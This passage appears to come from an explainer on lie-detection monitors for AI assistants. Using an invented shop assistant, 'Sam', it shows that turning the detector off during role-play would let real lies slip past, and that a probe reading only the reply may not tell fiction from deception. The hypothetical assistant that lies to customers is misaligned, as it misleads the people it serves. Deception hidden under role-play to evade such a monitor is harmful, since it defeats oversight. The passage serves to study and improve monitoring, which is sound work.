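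A developer could eliminate the fiction alarms by switching the detector off during role-play. In the invented example, this would spare a reviewer from checking up to 200 replies. But if Sam told 2 of the 5 real lies, the detector would miss both. The difference between Sam and the Marta of the story is whether the person reading the reply knows that it is fiction. A monitor could look for evidence of this in the user's request and in what the shop tells its customers, but a probe that reads only the assistant's reply may miss it.
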